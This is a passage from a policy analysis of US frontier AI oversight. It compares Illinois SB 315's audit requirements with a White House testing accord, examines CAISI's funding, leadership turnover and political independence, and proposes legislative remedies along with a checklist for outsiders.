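Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in the earlier laws too.

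| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Start | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies, if later |
| What the auditor checks | The company's own controls | Compliance with the law's main section, including the company's published safety framework |
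| Auditor's independence | "Independent", undefined | No financial interest on either side, and no pay that depends on the result |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted |
| Who sees the report | A board committee | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |

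The Illinois auditor's report must describe the methods used, any material departures from the law and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish the report. It can protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises or by restricting their notes. Anthropic has a joint business with Accenture, the parent of its first embedded evaluator, and it isn't clear whether such an arrangement would count as a forbidden financial interest.

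State officials don't see much more than the public does. The company makes the redactions and has to send the attorney general only the redacted copy. The audit covers only section 10 of the act, so it doesn't cover the duty in section 15 to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fines are also small, since a company with revenue of $500 million would be fined at most 0.2 per cent of that for a first violation.

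Still, the law can help enforce a voluntary testing agreement. Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own safety framework. If the developer promises in its framework to give CAISI the release checkpoint and 30 days' notice, the Illinois auditor has to check those promises, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them. Officials negotiating with a developer could ask it to include these promises in its framework.

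Congress may replace the law before the first audit. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and require reviews by independent verification organisations.

### CAISI's money and its directors

CAISI has far less money than the companies it tests. Transformer calculated in July that it had about $15 million for the year, counting its $10 million allocation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer put the British figure at almost six times as much. That roughly agrees with the Associated Press' ratio of one to eight, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The computing credits that OpenAI gave METR's team for one short investigation equal 4 per cent of CAISI's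 annual allocation. With so little money, CAISI may have to accept favours from the companies it tests.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The centre had three heads in about four months, during which the government restricted two companies' models. The Associated Press also mentions staff departures but doesn't give a number.

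Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the results had little effect on officials' June decisions. It also points out that the companies' safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings in confidence, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that it found fewer.

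### Should the testers sit close to the White House?

CAISI's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press. Others say that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The reply has some merit. The centre's work was barely noticed in June, when it operated at arm's length. A White House official attributed the planned move of three senior officials to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA, citing The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the centre, according to the same report. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, but the institute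 has still published awkward results about American models.

The promise of more money is less convincing, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the White House can only request an increase. There is no sign yet that the new arrangement has brought any extra funding.

The critics point to the order to stop publishing, the removal of Burns, and reports that the centre dropped findings on Chinese propaganda. These are good evidence that politics affects who runs the centre and what it releases, but not yet that politics affects its scores. The critics haven't produced a case in which someone changed a test result.

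The word "informally" is the most worrying part of the request, because a White House official could ask by telephone for a result to be softened, leaving no written request for an investigator to find later. The White House could have most of the influence it wants through a formal reporting line, with a record of every request to change or withhold a finding.

Testers can also gain influence without being close to anyone powerful. In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department freely. The board's influence comes from publishing its findings, since it can't order an airline to do anything. CAISI has largely lost the ability to publish its own findings.

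### Remedies for the government's side

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so an administration could close it without anyone's approval. Several bills would change this. A bipartisan group of senators introduced one in February, and the House Science Committee advanced another on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the House bills had reached the floor by mid-September. Their main author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, was then hoping for a vote in December.

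The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have authorised $100 million a year, slightly more than Britain spends. Transformer reports that a procedural rule limited the House committee's bill to $20 million. Both figures are ceilings, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget.

A statute would also define the centre's purpose. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports a statute but wants the centre to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law written that way could make the centre permanent but leave testing optional. To protect the tests, Congress would have to require the centre to evaluate models and to let its technical staff determine the results.

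The House committee's bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with finding fault in a profitable product. War and State have their own conflicts, since both might want to use a powerful model as well as test it.

An **inspector general** can investigate interference after the fact, as the Commerce Department's did in a similar case. In September 2019 Trump said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and government forecasters there said that it didn't. Their parent agency then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters, and the inspector general found that the department had required it to do so. The report came out the following summer, which would be far too late for a 30-day review, but officials who expect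 an investigation may be more careful. However, a president can remove the investigator. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and although a judge later found this unlawful, she didn't reinstate them.

Reports to legislators work faster if they are automatic. Representative Ro Khanna's questions about CAISI in August had little force because he was in the minority party. A law could require the centre to tell the senior members of both parties, twice a year, how many models it tested, how many days it had for each, every refusal of access, and every outside request to change or withhold a finding. The reports would cost almost nothing and would expose the kind of interference critics fear, so requiring them is probably the best first step.

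**An appeal process for developers** protects them if the testing body is wrong or biased. American drug companies can take a scientific disagreement to a more senior official at the regulator, who aims to answer within 30 days. An AI review is too short for a 30-day wait, but two experts who took no part in the test could answer within three working days, and the final report could include their opinion. A company that loses should not be able to appeal again with the same evidence, because it could use repeated appeals to use up the review period.

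**Rules on moving between agency and industry** need to be narrow. Staff on loan are one risk, and the senators' bill would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. But the Burns case shows the opposite risk, that a government may reject good people because of where they used to work. Federal ethics rules already generally require new officials to step aside for a year from matters involving a former employer. Under such a rule, Burns could have led the centre while someone else signed off on Anthropic's models. A waiting period like the one proposed earlier for testers would also have applied to him after he left.

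### A checklist for outsiders

The former CFIUS official suggests judging the accord by the standard that American law sets for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The questions below apply that standard to both sides. A journalist, legislator or investor can look for most of the evidence without access to secret information. An arrangement that fails one or two of the questions may just be new. But if the terms are secret and nobody outside the two parties sees the results, outsiders have no way to verify good answers to the other questions.

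| Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the terms? | A published agreement, with any secret annex named as such |
| What triggers notice? | A date or event that the developer can't move at will |
| Does it cover models that only staff use? | An explicit clause on internal deployment |
| Did officials test the released model? | Matching hashes, or a published list of changes since the test |
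| What could the testers not see? | A section on limits in their report |
| Does anyone independent check logs and computing records? | A named auditor and the share of chip-hours it could trace |
| Who hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor? | Contract terms that rule out payment by result |
| Who receives the full audit report? | At least one public official outside the company |
| Can employees report a breach safely? | A named contact and a ban on retaliation that covers the testing agreement |
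| Who can change or withhold the government's findings? | A record of such requests, open to legislators of both parties |
| Do officials treat rival companies alike? | The same tests and publication rules for favoured, disfavoured and foreign developers |
| Has a review ever changed anything? | Dated examples of a fix, a delay or a narrower release |
| What happens when the developer breaks the terms? | A penalty larger than the profit from an early launch |
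| What happens when the government does? | An appeal, a court or an inspector with power to obtain documents |
| Would it survive a new director or president? | A statute, a multi-year budget and staff who stay |
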